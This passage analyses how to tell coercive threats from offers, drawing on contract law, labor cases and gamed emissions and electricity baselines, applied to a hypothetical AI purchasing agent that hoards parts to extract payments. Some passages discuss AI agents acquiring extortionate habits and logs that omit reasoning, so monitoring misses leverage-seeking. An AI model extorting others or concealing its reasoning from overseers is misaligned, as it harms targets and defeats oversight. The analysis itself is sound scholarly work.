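In *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) turn this exception into the main rule. They would let victims cancel agreements resulting from earlier investments made solely to transfer wealth. A's bonds fit that description, so all three approaches could reach the same result when A commits in advance. But a court applying Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's exception has to decide whether A put up the bond for the sake of the threat, so it must again ask what A would have done if A could not threaten.

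The approaches still conflict when a threat becomes credible without special preparation. A supplier can withhold deliveries one day at a time, losing little each day while its customer loses a lot. Elhauge says that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would uphold the resulting price increase because each day's threat is credible. He would void it because the supplier would have kept delivering if it had no prospect of a better price. The same applies to A if it buys the month's stock in ten small lots to wear B down.

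Elhauge also argues that tests based on credibility are circular. Suppose A has no bond and would buy the parts after a refusal only to keep nineteen other workshops paying. A's threat is credible if payments are final, because A then has an income to protect, but not if workshops can reclaim their payments. A credibility test therefore supports making payments final only if they already are, so it can't help a rule-maker choose between the two rules. On the no-threat baseline, A has no income from the other workshops and leaves B alone under either rule.

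### Rocks and known refusers

People discussing decision theory online have proposed similar tests, partly because they want to design AI systems that trade willingly but are hard to extort. One proposal is to forecast what the extorter would do if it believed that extortion was impossible. This is close to the no-threat baseline, but the timing of the belief matters. If A gives up hope of payment only on April 1, its unconditional bond still makes it buy the parts, so we must suppose that A already had no such hope in March.

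Another proposal is to imagine that the target is a rock. In one example, a builder agrees to make a car for £100 under a contract that doesn't specify the color. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the customer wants black. The builder then commits to using green unless the customer pays another £10. If the customer were a rock, the builder would use black paint, so his demand is extortion. But someone could build a rock that automatically pays £10 whenever it hears the word "green", and the builder would threaten that rock too. The test therefore works only if "rock" means something that can never pay.

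Like the predicted-behavior test, the rock test fails if one applies it after A has committed. With its unconditional bond in place, A buys the parts whether B is a workshop or a rock. Even if one applies the test in March, imagining one rock may not be enough. If A is considering a rule that covers twenty workshops, and only B is a rock, the rule can still earn money from the other nineteen, so A adopts it and buys B's parts. To catch A, the rule-maker has to imagine that all twenty targets are rocks.

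A third proposal looks at the target's reputation. A target of extortion is better off if others know that it refuses such demands, while a trading partner is better off if others know that it accepts good offers. For B, the answer depends on when one asks:

| | B's income if A knows B will refuse | B's income if A knows B will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A puts up the unconditional bond | 100 | 67 | Extortion |
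| After A puts it up | 35 | 67 | Trade |

A reputation for refusing would stop A from committing in March, but in April it costs B 32 a month. A rule-maker who checks B's interests when the letter arrives will conclude that A is offering a trade.

When the rule covers twenty workshops, this test can clear A even in March. A still profits if three of the others pay, so B's reputation for refusing wouldn't stop A, and B would rather be known as a payer. The workshops are better off as known refusers only if enough of them refuse together, so the rule-maker must ask about all the targets at once, as with the rocks.

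Under the known-refuser test, some people whom most of us would defend also count as extortionists. Suppose one of two flatmates has always done the housework and announces that she will stop unless the other does half. If she had known that he would never do any, she might have gone on cleaning and he would have been better off, so by this test she is extorting him.

### Choosing what to remove from the world

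A rule-maker who uses the no-threat baseline has to decide exactly what A can no longer do. If A is only barred from sending letters, it could still buy up the parts in silence and wait for B to ask what it would take to make it stop. The rule-maker therefore has to remove A's gain as well as its message. That includes the gain from all of A's targets, because A might harm B to frighten someone else.

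Removing everyone's threats would go too far. Suppose A's plant uses the part, and A stockpiles it only because it fears that agent C will corner the market and demand a ransom. If nobody could threaten, A would not need the stockpile. Its proposal to leave some parts for B at a price would then look contrived, although A has an honest reason to buy them. The rule-maker should remove A's gains from threatening and leave C as it is.

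The rule also has to specify which gains come from threatening, which is close to the question the test is supposed to answer. Suppose that instead of asking B for money to stay away, A buys the whole stock and resells it to B for 30 more than B used to pay. B again ends up with 70. If the extra 30 counts as a gain from threatening, the rule may also apply to a merchant who buys goods early because he expects their price to rise. If it doesn't count, A can easily keep collecting from B by reselling.

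The starting date also affects what the test can expose. If A is an AI agent, its operator could try to run the test directly by restoring A to its state in February, ruling out any payments from workshops, and watching whether A still puts up a bond. This would expose a bond that A chose for leverage, but not a taste for hoarding parts that A acquired in training, because A would already have that taste in February.

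### Agents that like the harm

If an operator builds an agent to enjoy holding the whole stock of a part, the agent will buy it even if no threat were possible. The rule-maker then has to ask what the operator would have done. Without the prospect of payments, the operator would have had no reason to build in a taste that costs 5 a month, so the taste is contrived in the same way as a bond. This argument works if one person chose the taste with B's money in mind.

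A commitment to harm may arise without anyone planning it. Suppose a hundred purchasing agents pick up random habits in training, and one of them hoards parts that have a single supplier. Workshops pay its operator to make it stop, other operators notice the income, and soon most of them run copies of it. If threats were impossible, the habit would have lost money and the operators would have trained it out, so the copies' behavior is contrived on a literal reading of Elhauge's definition. But an operator who buys a copy may know only that it performs well, and a fine for threats would punish someone who hadn't planned any threat.

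Some parties want to cause the harm for reasons unrelated to money. *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress* (Bayern 2015) criticizes an earlier version of Seidenfeld and Mungan's rule, under which a threat is improper if the speaker would get nothing from the threatened act except what the victim pays. A landowner who enjoys his neighbor's suffering passes this rule when he threatens to plant a row of trees that will spoil her view, because he does value the trees. The contrived-threat test has the same weakness, since he would plant them even if he could never ask her for money. Nozick's slave owner also passes if he beat his slave with no thought of gain.

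Another of Bayern's examples shows how hard it can be to tell what someone would do if no threat were possible. An environmentalist wants to close a dry cleaner that uses a toxic solvent. She tells the owner to sell her the business for $50,000, less than it is worth, or she will open a cheaper shop across the street and run it at a loss until he fails. She is threatening an unprofitable act to get a low price, but she may want him out of business so badly that she would open the shop even if she couldn't use it as a threat. A court would have to measure how much she values getting rid of the solvent.

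Elhauge partly accepts this difficulty. If courts were perfect, he would treat a threat made in genuine anger as a warning, unless the speaker had worked himself into the anger on purpose. Because anger is easy to fake and hard to measure, he supports the legal requirement of an objective reason or a concrete benefit, even though courts will then sometimes void a deal that followed a sincere warning. The requirement would stop a spiteful landowner from charging for his restraint, but it also gives A another reason to prefer a side contract that pays it 3 a month, which a court can verify.

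### Strikes, prices and lawsuits

Many accepted practices are commitments made for leverage. Striking workers lose their pay, and few would strike if it could win them nothing. Bayern points out that a pure version of the rent-seeking test would forbid every threat to strike, even though labor law protects strikes for the sake of longer-term benefits. A union that builds up a strike fund has also prepared to make its threat credible.

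Whether a strike counts as a threat under the no-threat baseline depends on how much of the bargain is removed. If only the demand for higher wages is removed, the workers carry on at the old rate, so a strike leaves the employer worse off than the baseline and the demand is a threat. A strike leaves the employer no worse off if the whole exchange of work for pay is removed, because the workers would not work for free. But removing the whole exchange would also mean that Austin made no threat, since it would not have supplied gear parts for free. To allow strikes but condemn Austin, a rule-maker has to treat Austin's signed contract as part of the baseline and the workers' existing arrangement as something they may withdraw from.

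A shop with fixed prices is easier to defend. Suppose a loaf costs a baker 1 and he never sells it for less than 3. A customer who would pay 2.50 leaves without bread, and the baker gives up a profit of 1.50 so that others keep paying full price. Most people would not call this coercion, because the customer is no worse off than before. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues the same about the bookseller. The no-threat baseline gives the same result if one removes the whole price.

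When the parties already have a contract, Elhauge also looks at the size of the demand. In his example, a supplier agrees to sell metal castings for 50 cents each, and then the price of metal rises. Rivals charge 55 cents but need several months to deliver. A threat to stop unless the customer pays 55 cents could be a warning, but a threat to stop unless she pays 75 is contrived, because a smaller increase would have been enough to keep the supplier working.

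If this limit applied to strangers, a company whose plant gains 15 a month from the parts could charge B no more than 15 to leave them on the market. Every seller who asked for more than the lowest price he would accept would be making a contrived threat. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2014), in *Duress as Rent Seeking*, avoid a similar result by making an exception for bargaining over new contracts. They admit that a party who turns down a profitable offer to get a better one is seeking rent, but they regard haggling as the most efficient way to find out whether a deal is worth making. Bayern replies that the exception undermines their test because it draws an inconsistent line between agreements that courts should cancel and those they should uphold.

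Bayern would leave most of these cases to property law. A landowner who has bought the right to plant trees can plant them or take money not to, whether or not he likes trees. This takes less work than examining the motive behind every contract, and people know in advance what they may do. It also leaves A free to act, since A has the right to buy the parts.

Lawsuits show why a rule-maker might want to allow some contrived threats. Suppose a plumber is owed 500 but would have to spend 800 to sue. She would never sue if she couldn't use the threat to get a settlement. Bayern finds it startling that a rule against rent-seeking would treat her demand for payment as duress, even though the money is legally hers. Elhauge sets aside cases in which the speaker has a separate legal power to compel the result, and a valid debt may be one of them. A shop that prosecutes every shoplifter, spending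 far more than the goods are worth, makes a similar commitment for its effect on others.

B, too, is seeking leverage when it commits to retaliate if A buys up the parts. The predicted-behavior test clears both A and B. The no-threat baseline reverses both results, because B would not have committed to retaliation if it could never have gained from the threat. A rule-maker who wants to stop A's threat and allow B's has to decide whether B is entitled to find the parts on the market, which a forecast of A's behavior can't settle.

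## Can the reason for a commitment be proved?

A rule-maker can often prove that an agent committed itself for leverage if the commitment was costly and had no other use. Agent A's bond is an easy case, because A doesn't need the parts and loses money every month that workshop B refuses to pay. The case is harder if a company has some use for the parts but also noticed, before committing to buy them, that B would pay to keep them on the market.

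Under the contrived-threat test, an agent's reasons matter only as evidence of what the agent would have done in a world without threats, whereas a rule about purpose makes the reasons themselves decisive.

### The decision and the announcement

In Nozick's example, an employer says before a vote that his plant will close if the union wins. Nozick counts this as a threat if part of the employer's reason for deciding to close is that closing makes a union win worse for the workers, whatever his reason for telling them.

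If closing the site would cost the employer money, he can only have decided to close it to frighten the workers, so he is making a threat. He is still making a threat if he first signs a sale of the site, although signing would let him pass the predicted-behavior test.

The indifferent employer is a difficult case for a forecaster, but Nozick's criterion also clearly classifies his statement as a threat, because the wish to influence the vote tipped his decision. An employer who would close anyway is giving a warning, even if he announces the closure to change votes. Critics can object that this makes the distinction unstable, since both employers are trying to influence the workers.

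For A, the relevant decision is the one it made in March. By April, A has an ordinary reason to buy the parts, because it would otherwise lose its bond of 6. But A put up the bond to make refusing worse for B, so its demand is a threat.

A doesn't have to want B's money for this to hold. The university handout on Nozick describes a robber who has bet that his victim will refuse to pay. The robber hopes for a refusal, but he is still making a threat, because he chose the penalty to make refusing worse. Similarly, A might hope that B refuses, so that nineteen other workshops see what happens.

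### Predictions that an employer may make

American labor law has a similar rule for employers who talk about closing. Sinclair, one of the companies in the U.S. Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), had told its workers that its finances were precarious, that a "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike to get its way, and that a strike would probably shut the plant. Sinclair claimed that free speech protected these statements.

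The Court ruled against Sinclair. An employer may predict the effects of a union only if he bases the prediction on objective fact. He may describe "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control", or report that management has already decided to close the plant if the union wins. A sincere belief that the plant will close isn't enough unless he can prove that it will. The union at Sinclair had not yet made any demands, so the company had no basis for saying the union would have to strike. Sinclair also admitted it had no grounds for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

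A's bond fails the first half of this standard, because A chose to put it up and controls the resulting purchases. The second half is more of a problem, because by April A has already decided to buy the parts and can prove it.

### A decision already taken

The exception for decisions already taken goes back to a footnote in *Textile Workers v. Darlington*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1965. Darlington ran a textile mill in South Carolina and had threatened to close it if the union won. On September 6, 1956, the workers narrowly voted for the union. Six days later the directors voted to liquidate the company. The mill stopped work in November, and the company auctioned its machinery in December.

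The Court held that an employer may close his whole business, even out of spite, but may not close part of it to discourage unions in his remaining plants if he could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The family that controlled Darlington ran 17 textile manufacturers with 27 mills, so workers at the other mills had reason to pay attention to the closure.

The distinction depends on what the employer stands to gain later. An employer who closes everything for good gets only personal satisfaction, while one who closes a single plant may gain leverage over the workers in the others. The Court also distinguished permanent closures from shutdowns in which the plant would reopen if the workers gave up the union. A's purchases resemble such shutdowns, since A stops buying when B pays. If A's rule covers twenty workshops, buying up B's parts after B refuses also resembles closing one mill to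 frighten workers at the others.

In the footnote, the Court distinguished threatening to close from announcing a decision to close that the board of directors had already made. It recognized that this could encourage employers to decide early, because the announcement might deter workers from voting for the union, and then the employer would never have to close. The Court knowingly left this kind of advance commitment lawful. It thought that only marginal businesses would try it, because a successful employer would not risk the workers voting for the union anyway. The only remedy it saw was to let the labor board forbid the employer to carry out the decision, and it didn't consider the problem serious enough for that.

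Both arguments are weaker for A. A mill owner who loses the gamble loses his mill, but A loses only 5 a month and makes a profit overall if more than one workshop in seven pays. Ordering A to stop buying parts it doesn't need is also much less drastic than ordering someone to stay in business.

So a rule-maker who accepts "we have already decided" as a complete defense again lets people get around the test by committing in advance. He can prevent this by examining the decision as well as the announcement, as the Court did for partial closings. An employer who truthfully reports a decision to close one of his plants may still have broken the law by making that decision.

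This requires proof of purpose, which can take a long time. The labor board had found that hostility to the union caused the closing, but it had looked only at the effect on Darlington's own workers. The Court sent the case back for findings about the other mills, and said that a foreseeable effect on them was not enough without evidence that the employer had aimed at it. More than eleven years after the mill closed, Butzner (1968) restated this rule for an appeals court in *Darlington Mfg. Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd*. If B paid A 33 a month while waiting eleven years for a verdict, B would pay 4,356 in total.

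### Reasons outside a party's control

American courts apply a stricter standard when one party to a contract demands a change in its terms. *T&S Brass v. Pic-Air* (1986), which Elhauge cites against costs and debts that a party creates for itself, requires a legitimate commercial reason outside the party's control.

If a rule-maker applied this standard to strangers, A's bond would fail it, but an honest company's plant might fail it too, since the company needs the parts only because it decided to build the plant. Most business reasons start with a decision the company itself made. To tell the plant from the bond, the rule-maker has to ask why the company decided to build the plant, which is the question about purpose again.

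Courts also want the reason to be objective. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, accepts a cost increase of 17 percent as a possible reason. Elhauge would be suspicious if the contract already raised the price to cover such an increase, because the parties would then have agreed in advance on what would keep the supplier working.

*Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902) shows why anger usually doesn't count. Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus 2 cents a salmon. Once there, they refused to continue unless the company raised the $50 to $100. They blamed defective nets, but the courts didn't believe them. The company agreed because it had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not get replacement workers in time for the short season. The appeals court refused to enforce the raise.

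Suppose the fishermen had been so angry that they would have gone home even if no raise was possible. Voiding the raise would then hurt the company, which would rather pay $100 than lose the season. But if courts accepted anger as a reason, they would hear the claim in every case. They would have to tell real anger from faked or cultivated anger and decide whether it was strong enough to outweigh a season's wages.

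An operator could give an AI agent something like a temper by rewarding it during training when it punishes refusals. That temper may be easier to trace than a person's, because somebody had to choose the reward.

### Evidence about an AI agent

The decision in the fishermen's case depended on evidence that they made their demand when the company could no longer replace them, and that they had little to gain by leaving. They would have lost their wages and had to pay for their own journey home. The appeals court did not object to a raise from $50 to $60 that many of them had obtained before leaving San Francisco, when the company could still have hired someone else.

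Investigators can look for the same things in A's case, and an AI agent usually leaves more records than a crew of fishermen.

| Evidence | What would suggest leverage | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A looked up B's suppliers just before putting up the bond | A was studying the market for a plant of its own |
| Exit clause | A may stop buying only if B pays | Many contracts allow release for a fee |
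| Lack of other benefit | The parts sit unused | A feared a shortage, or its plans fell through |
| Instructions | The operator told A to look for companies that would pay to be left alone | The operator only told A to raise its income |
| Written reasoning | A estimated what B would pay before it committed | A was estimating the resale value of the stock |

The lack of any other benefit is probably the most useful evidence, because it is hard to hide and investigators don't need A's files to see it. In the Medicaid case, Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the states, based on the nature of the threat and the programs involved, that the threat's only purpose was to force them into the expansion.

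Written reasoning can reveal a plan, but a log that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that the agent had none, because a language model can act on considerations it never writes down. Operators can also make the logs less useful by keeping only the agents whose logs look harmless, since they may end up with agents that still seek leverage but don't mention it.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose that one in ten agents that buy up a part do it for leverage. Suppose also that these agents are four times as likely as the others to leave the parts unused, and five times as likely to have an exit clause that depends on payment. An agent with both features is then seeking leverage with odds of

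$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 5 = \frac{20}{9}$$

or a probability of about 69 percent. If suspicious timing is three times as likely among leverage seekers, it raises the figure to 87 percent. This calculation assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent among agents of each type. They may not be. A company whose plans for a plant fell through might leave the parts unused and negotiate a paid release for the same innocent reason.

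The evidence may also show that nobody intended the harm at the start. An operator might tell A to raise its income, and A might come up with the bond by itself. A's reasoning could then prove A's purpose but not the operator's. A rule-maker could hold the operator responsible for harm it should have foreseen, but this would go further than the Court went in *Darlington*, where a foreseeable effect was not enough.

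### More than one reason

Roger Milliken, Darlington's president, testified that he had hoped new machinery would make the mill competitive, and that the union's victory had reduced that hope. If this was true, he had a business reason for closing the mill as well as a dislike of the union. The labor board still found that hostility to the union motivated the closing.

A rule about purpose needs a standard for commitments made for more than one reason. In *Wolf v. Marlton*, the court objected to a threat to resell a house for the "sole purpose" of injuring the builder's business. Nozick requires only that worsening the other side's alternative be part of the reason. A rule-maker could choose a standard between these two and ask whether the agent would have made the commitment without the prospect of payment, as the contrived-threat test does.

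Suppose A has some use for the parts, and its cost of 5 a month is before subtracting the value of that use. In each row below, A was also counting on B's payment when it committed to buying.

| Monthly value of the parts to A | A's result if B never pays | Leverage is the only reason | Leverage made the difference | Leverage is part of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | Threat | Threat | Threat |
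| 3 | −2 | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| 8 | 3 | No threat | No threat | Threat |

The sole-purpose standard is too easy to satisfy. A only has to find some minor use for the parts, even one that wouldn't justify buying them. Nozick's standard is too hard to satisfy. A company that makes a profit of 3 by buying the parts could be condemned because its managers also thought about what B might pay. Companies would learn to keep such thoughts out of their records, and a dishonest company that did so would be harder to convict than an honest one that didn't.

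The middle standard seems the best of the three, but it requires investigators to estimate whether the parts are worth more than 5 a month to A. A knows much more about their value than the investigators do and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

### Condemning honest warnings

Investigators' mistakes can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If they wrongly let B reclaim its 30 from a company whose plant gains 15 a month from the parts, the company will buy the parts, and B will get 35 instead of 70. If they wrongly clear an agent with an unconditional bond, B keeps 67 instead of the 100 it would have had under a rule that deterred the bond.

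Wrongly condemning the honest company costs B 35, and wrongly clearing the bonded agent costs B 33. If investigators care only about B, they should condemn a demand when they are at least 51 percent sure that the agent committed itself for leverage. If they care about the combined income of both parties, they need to be about 89 percent sure, because wrongly condemning the honest company reduces the total from 100 to 50, while wrongly clearing the bonded agent reduces it only to 94, since most of what B loses goes to A. This second threshold falls if some workshops refuse to pay, because A then buys up their parts and each refusal costs the two sides a combined 70.

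The 87 percent probability in the earlier example would be enough to protect B but not quite enough to satisfy someone who cared only about the total. Judges can also get the facts wrong in cases that look clear. Elhauge notes that some scholars, including Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, dispute the findings in *Alaska Packers*. If the nets were defective, the fishermen may have had a good reason to stop.

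Wrongly clearing a threat can have lasting effects too. In *Gissel*, the Court cited a study of American union elections between 1960 and 1962, some of which the labor board ordered rerun because of misconduct. Unions won 29 percent of the reruns that followed threats to close or move a plant, compared with 75 percent of those that followed threats to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union. The workplaces may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that a ruling against a threat doesn't always undo its effect.

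Investigators could make fewer mistakes by ignoring harms below some threshold. Elhauge defends a similar threshold in contract law, arguing that litigation and wrong verdicts would cost more than the harm itself. But an agent with many targets could exploit such a threshold. Buying one of the month's ten lots costs A 0.5 and costs the workshop 6.5. If investigators ignored harms below 10, A could threaten twenty workshops with the loss of one lot each, collect 3 from each, and make 60 a month.

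A rule-maker could also require the speaker to prove its reasons. Sinclair complained that the line between predictions and threats was too vague. The Court replied that an employer controls the relationship with his workers and knows it best, so he can at least avoid statements he has reason to think will mislead them. A company with a real plant can show investigators its production schedule, which does it little harm unless the schedule is a trade secret. An agent that posted a bond to gain leverage would have to fabricate evidence of a plant.

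This would still leave many disputes about why a company committed itself. The date of the commitment is usually easier to prove, especially if an outsider holds the bond.

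## Can the baseline be frozen at an earlier date?

A rule-maker can stop an agent from using recent commitments to disguise a threat by judging its demand against a forecast based on everything known at an earlier date, D. The forecast covers what agent A would likely do to workshop B in the month of the demand if A made no demand and took on no new commitments after D. If refusing the demand would leave B worse off than under that forecast, the demand is a threat. To apply this test, the rule-maker has to find out when A made its commitments, but doesn't need to know why.

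Suppose D is January 1. A puts up its unconditional bond on March 1 and asks B for money on April 1. On January 1, A had no reason to buy the parts, so B's baseline is 100. B gets 35 by refusing, which is below the baseline, so the demand is a threat. If A had put up the same bond the previous December 1, a forecaster on January 1 would have expected A to buy the parts. B's baseline would then be 35, so the demand would be an offer.

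The rule has to exclude new commitments explicitly because a good forecaster might predict the bond. If A's operator was known for such schemes, a forecast made on January 1 could include a bond in March and a purchase in April. A would then get the low baseline because its scheme was predictable.

A frozen baseline would defeat the plan to repeal Medicaid and replace it with a broader "Medicaid II". If the baseline date D falls before the repeal, the states' baseline includes the old program. A state that turns down the new program ends up with nothing, which is worse than its baseline, so Congress is making a threat.

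### Choosing the date

Suppose that A looked up B's suppliers on February 20, put up its bond on March 1 and first wrote to B on April 1. The result then depends on how the rule sets D:

| How the rule sets D | D in this case | Result | How A could turn its demand into an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed calendar date | January 1 | Threat | Put up the bond before January 1 |
| Twelve months before the demand | April 1 of last year | Threat | Wait a year before writing to B |
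| First contact between A and B | April 1 | Offer | It already has |
| When A could first foresee gaining from B | February 20 | Threat | Commit before looking at any workshop |

A fixed date, D, is the easiest to apply. If the rule-maker announces D in advance, though, agents will hurry to commit before it. The Boomerang protocol's compulsory delay wouldn't stop them, since they could register early enough to be bound by D. The rule-maker could instead choose a date that has already passed. Only agents that had guessed the date beforehand could exploit that. But ten years after D, most of the agents he has to judge may not have existed on that date.

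A rolling lag keeps the date recent, but A can wait until the lag has passed. If A puts up its bond and buys the parts for twelve months without writing to B, it loses 60 and B loses 780. A then keeps 27 a month and recovers its loss in the third month. A can avoid losing the 60 by post-dating the bond, so that it forfeits the money only for months from next March onwards in which it buys no parts. Any forecast made after A signs will include those purchases, so the lag only delays A's income by a year.

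The rule-maker could prevent post-dating by measuring what A was doing on D instead of what it was forecast to do later. A would then have to do real harm, but only for as long as the measurement lasted.

First contact is the weakest choice because A decides when to write. American law on plea bargaining uses something similar. Elhauge discusses *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), in which a prosecutor made clear at the start of plea talks that he intended to seek a more serious indictment, and did so when the talks failed. The Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that he could just as well have brought the charge first and offered to drop it. It distinguished the case from one in which a prosecutor adds a charge without notice after talks have ended. Elhauge replies that a prosecutor who overcharges from the outset to force a plea is also making a contrived threat, but he admits that courts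 seldom have evidence of what the prosecutor would otherwise have charged.

The date on which A could first foresee a gain fits the rule's purpose best, because A can't have made a commitment to get B's money before it could expect any. But A may have adopted its general purchasing rule before it had heard of B, while knowing that some workshops would pay. The baseline therefore has to predate the time when A could foresee gaining from any workshop of this kind. If A's operator designed A for this purpose, that time is before A existed. The rule-maker also has to establish what A or its operator could have known and when, and a frozen baseline was supposed to avoid that sort of dispute.

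### Plants paid to destroy waste gas

Some real schemes pay people according to how far they stay below a baseline. Under one of them, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), polluters in rich countries could buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Some projects were at chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22, a process that also produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. A plant earned 11,700 credits for every ton of HFC-23 it destroyed. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), destroying the gas cost less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008. A plant could profit from producing extra waste gas just to destroy it.

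The scheme's methodologies panel had discussed this danger early on. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, which the panel wrote in 2010 for the UN climate convention, describes two limits based on each plant's record from 2000 to 2004. One capped the refrigerant output that could earn credits at the plant's highest annual output in that period. The other capped the waste rate, the amount of HFC-23 per unit of refrigerant, at 3 percent or the plant's lowest annual rate in the period, whichever was lower. UNFCCC's *Accounting eligible HFC-23* combines the two, so that a plant can claim at most

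$$\min(H,\; Qw,\; Q_{\max}w)$$

tons of HFC-23 a year. Here *H* is the amount it actually generates, *Q* is its refrigerant output that year, *Q<sub>max</sub>* is its highest historical output and *w* is its historical waste rate.

Output was probably the easier limit to inflate, because a plant could raise it with a single year of high production, whereas raising the waste-rate limit would have meant running inefficiently in every year of the period. Carbon Pulse reports that some plants increased production while the scheme was setting their baselines. They also had time to react to the rules. According to UNFCCC (2005), the board approved the method and then ordered a review of it in September 2004, and the historical period didn't end until that December. Ordinary demand may explain part of the increase, since other producers in developing countries were also adding capacity from 2002.

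If the rule-maker bases B's baseline on A's record, he should therefore use the month that was best for B. With a 36-month record, A would then have to buy the parts every month, at a total cost of 180. If the rule-maker used the worst month, A could get the same baseline by buying the parts in just one month, for 5.

The limits seem to have stopped some gaming. The panel found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their output limit, two stayed below it, and six went over. The average waste rate also appeared to be falling. But plants that stop exactly at the limit may be producing up to it to earn credits. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

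Three large Russian projects show what can happen without such protection. They destroyed HFC-23 or another greenhouse gas, SF6, under Joint Implementation, a related UN scheme. The projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports this finding from Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*. At two or more of the plants, output of the main product didn't rise to match (Physics Today, *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities*, 2015), so demand for that product can't explain the extra gas.

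The comparison supports the use of limits but doesn't isolate their effect, because Joint Implementation had wider problems. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin judged in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) that about three quarters of all its credits probably didn't represent additional cuts in emissions.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, give a more favorable account of the CDM. They studied twelve plants in China and Mexico and compared the credits issued between 2006 and 2013 with estimates of what the plants would have emitted otherwise. They assumed that the plants would not have installed the equipment to destroy the gas without the scheme. Some credits didn't correspond to real cuts, but other cuts earned no credits because the plants' output would have grown beyond the old baselines. The two errors nearly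 canceled out.

Errors can cancel out for the climate because a ton of gas does the same damage wherever it comes from. Errors about workshops don't cancel out, because a rule-maker who wrongly allows a demand against B and wrongly forbids an honest deal with another workshop has harmed both workshops.

### Five days at a paper mill

Two paper mills in Maine needed much less time to change their baselines. Both had their own generators and joined a program in which the regional grid operator, ISO New England, paid large customers to draw less electricity from the grid. The operator measured the reduction against a baseline that it initially set over five days.

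In those five days, Rumford Paper Company cut its own generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and spent $120,000 on replacement power, according to FERC, the US energy regulator. It then went back to running its generator as usual, which FERC explains looked like a reduction compared with the inflated baseline. The mill offered reductions every day at the lowest permitted price. The grid operator nearly always accepted, which kept the inflated baseline in place under the program's terms.

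FERC found that Lincoln, the other mill, cut its generation by about 3 megawatts and spent $10,000. These small outlays earned the mills a lot of money. In a 2013 settlement, Rumford agreed to return about $2.8 million in profits and pay a $10 million penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*. For Lincoln, the figures were about $379,000 in repayments and a $5 million penalty, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

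FERC also penalized Competitive Energy Services, which had advised Rumford, and one of its principals, Richard Silkman. The firm disputed the case. Turkel, a newspaper reporter in Maine, quotes the firm as predicting that the allegations would not hold up in court.

If the rule-maker measured A's conduct over a single month, A could copy the mills. It would buy the parts that month for 5, which would set B's baseline at 35. After that, it would need only the conditional bond, so it would keep 30 a month instead of the 27 it keeps under the predicted-behavior test. Freezing the baseline can therefore make coercion more profitable if the baseline is badly measured.

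A proper forecast would have revealed what the mills were doing, because anyone who knew how they normally operated would have expected them to run their generators. The program used a measurement the mills could manipulate, so FERC had to correct the result by investigating their purpose. FERC's finding against Lincoln depended both on what was typical for the mill and on the mill having reduced generation intentionally.

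The rule that left the baseline in place is sensible, because without it customers who really used less electricity would lower their own baselines and soon earn nothing. B's payments create the same difficulty. If the rule-maker leaves out the months in which B paid, one bad month can support A's demands for years.

### Agents without a past

A new agent did nothing on D, so there is no conduct to freeze. The CDM faced this problem with new plants. Its method required a plant to have operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, according to the UNFCCC, so an investor couldn't build a new plant just to get paid for cleaning up its waste gas. A separate decision published by the UNFCCC recognized that issuing credits to newer plants could lead to more production of the refrigerant or its waste gas than would otherwise occur.

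The equivalent rule for coercion is to assume that any agent created after D would leave B alone. This stops A's operator from replacing A with a new agent that enjoys hoarding parts. But it also stops an honest company founded after D from charging B for parts that it needs. Over time, the rule will treat more companies this way.

It can also be unclear whether a frozen baseline still applies after a replacement. In a request about the method, CDM Watch (2010) describes a plant that replaced its worn-out reactor in 2009. The rules based the waste rate on the "originating plant" but didn't make entirely clear whether the old reactor's rate still applied to the new one. An AI agent may change more often than a reactor, since its operator might update the model every few months and change its instructions while keeping the same name and bank account.

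The rule-maker could avoid deciding whether an agent is still the same agent by attaching the record to the operator. The operator's record would then include the history of any agent it had run on D. But a seller might charge more for a company whose agents had been buying up parts before D, because the buyer would also acquire a baseline that lets it demand money from workshops.

### Harm that began before the date

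If the baseline is frozen at date D, the test still won't count proposals as coercive when they come from someone who was already doing the harm on D. Nozick's slave owner, for example, still counts as making an offer if the daily beatings were already predictable on D.

Freezing the baseline can even allow a demand that the predicted-behavior test would classify as coercive. Suppose that on D, A had a plant that used the parts, but A has since closed it. A would now leave B alone if it made no demand, so B's current baseline is 100, but the frozen baseline is still 35. A can make the threat to buy the parts solely to get paid, and under the rule this counts as an offer.

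The rule-maker can fix this by calculating both baselines and using the one that is better for B. The CDM's formula similarly takes the lowest of a plant's current and historical figures. Under this rule, A's demand counts as an offer only if harm was predictable on D and is still predictable now. This catches both the owner of the closed plant and an agent that copied the paper mills, because an agent with only the conditional bond would leave B alone if it made no demand.

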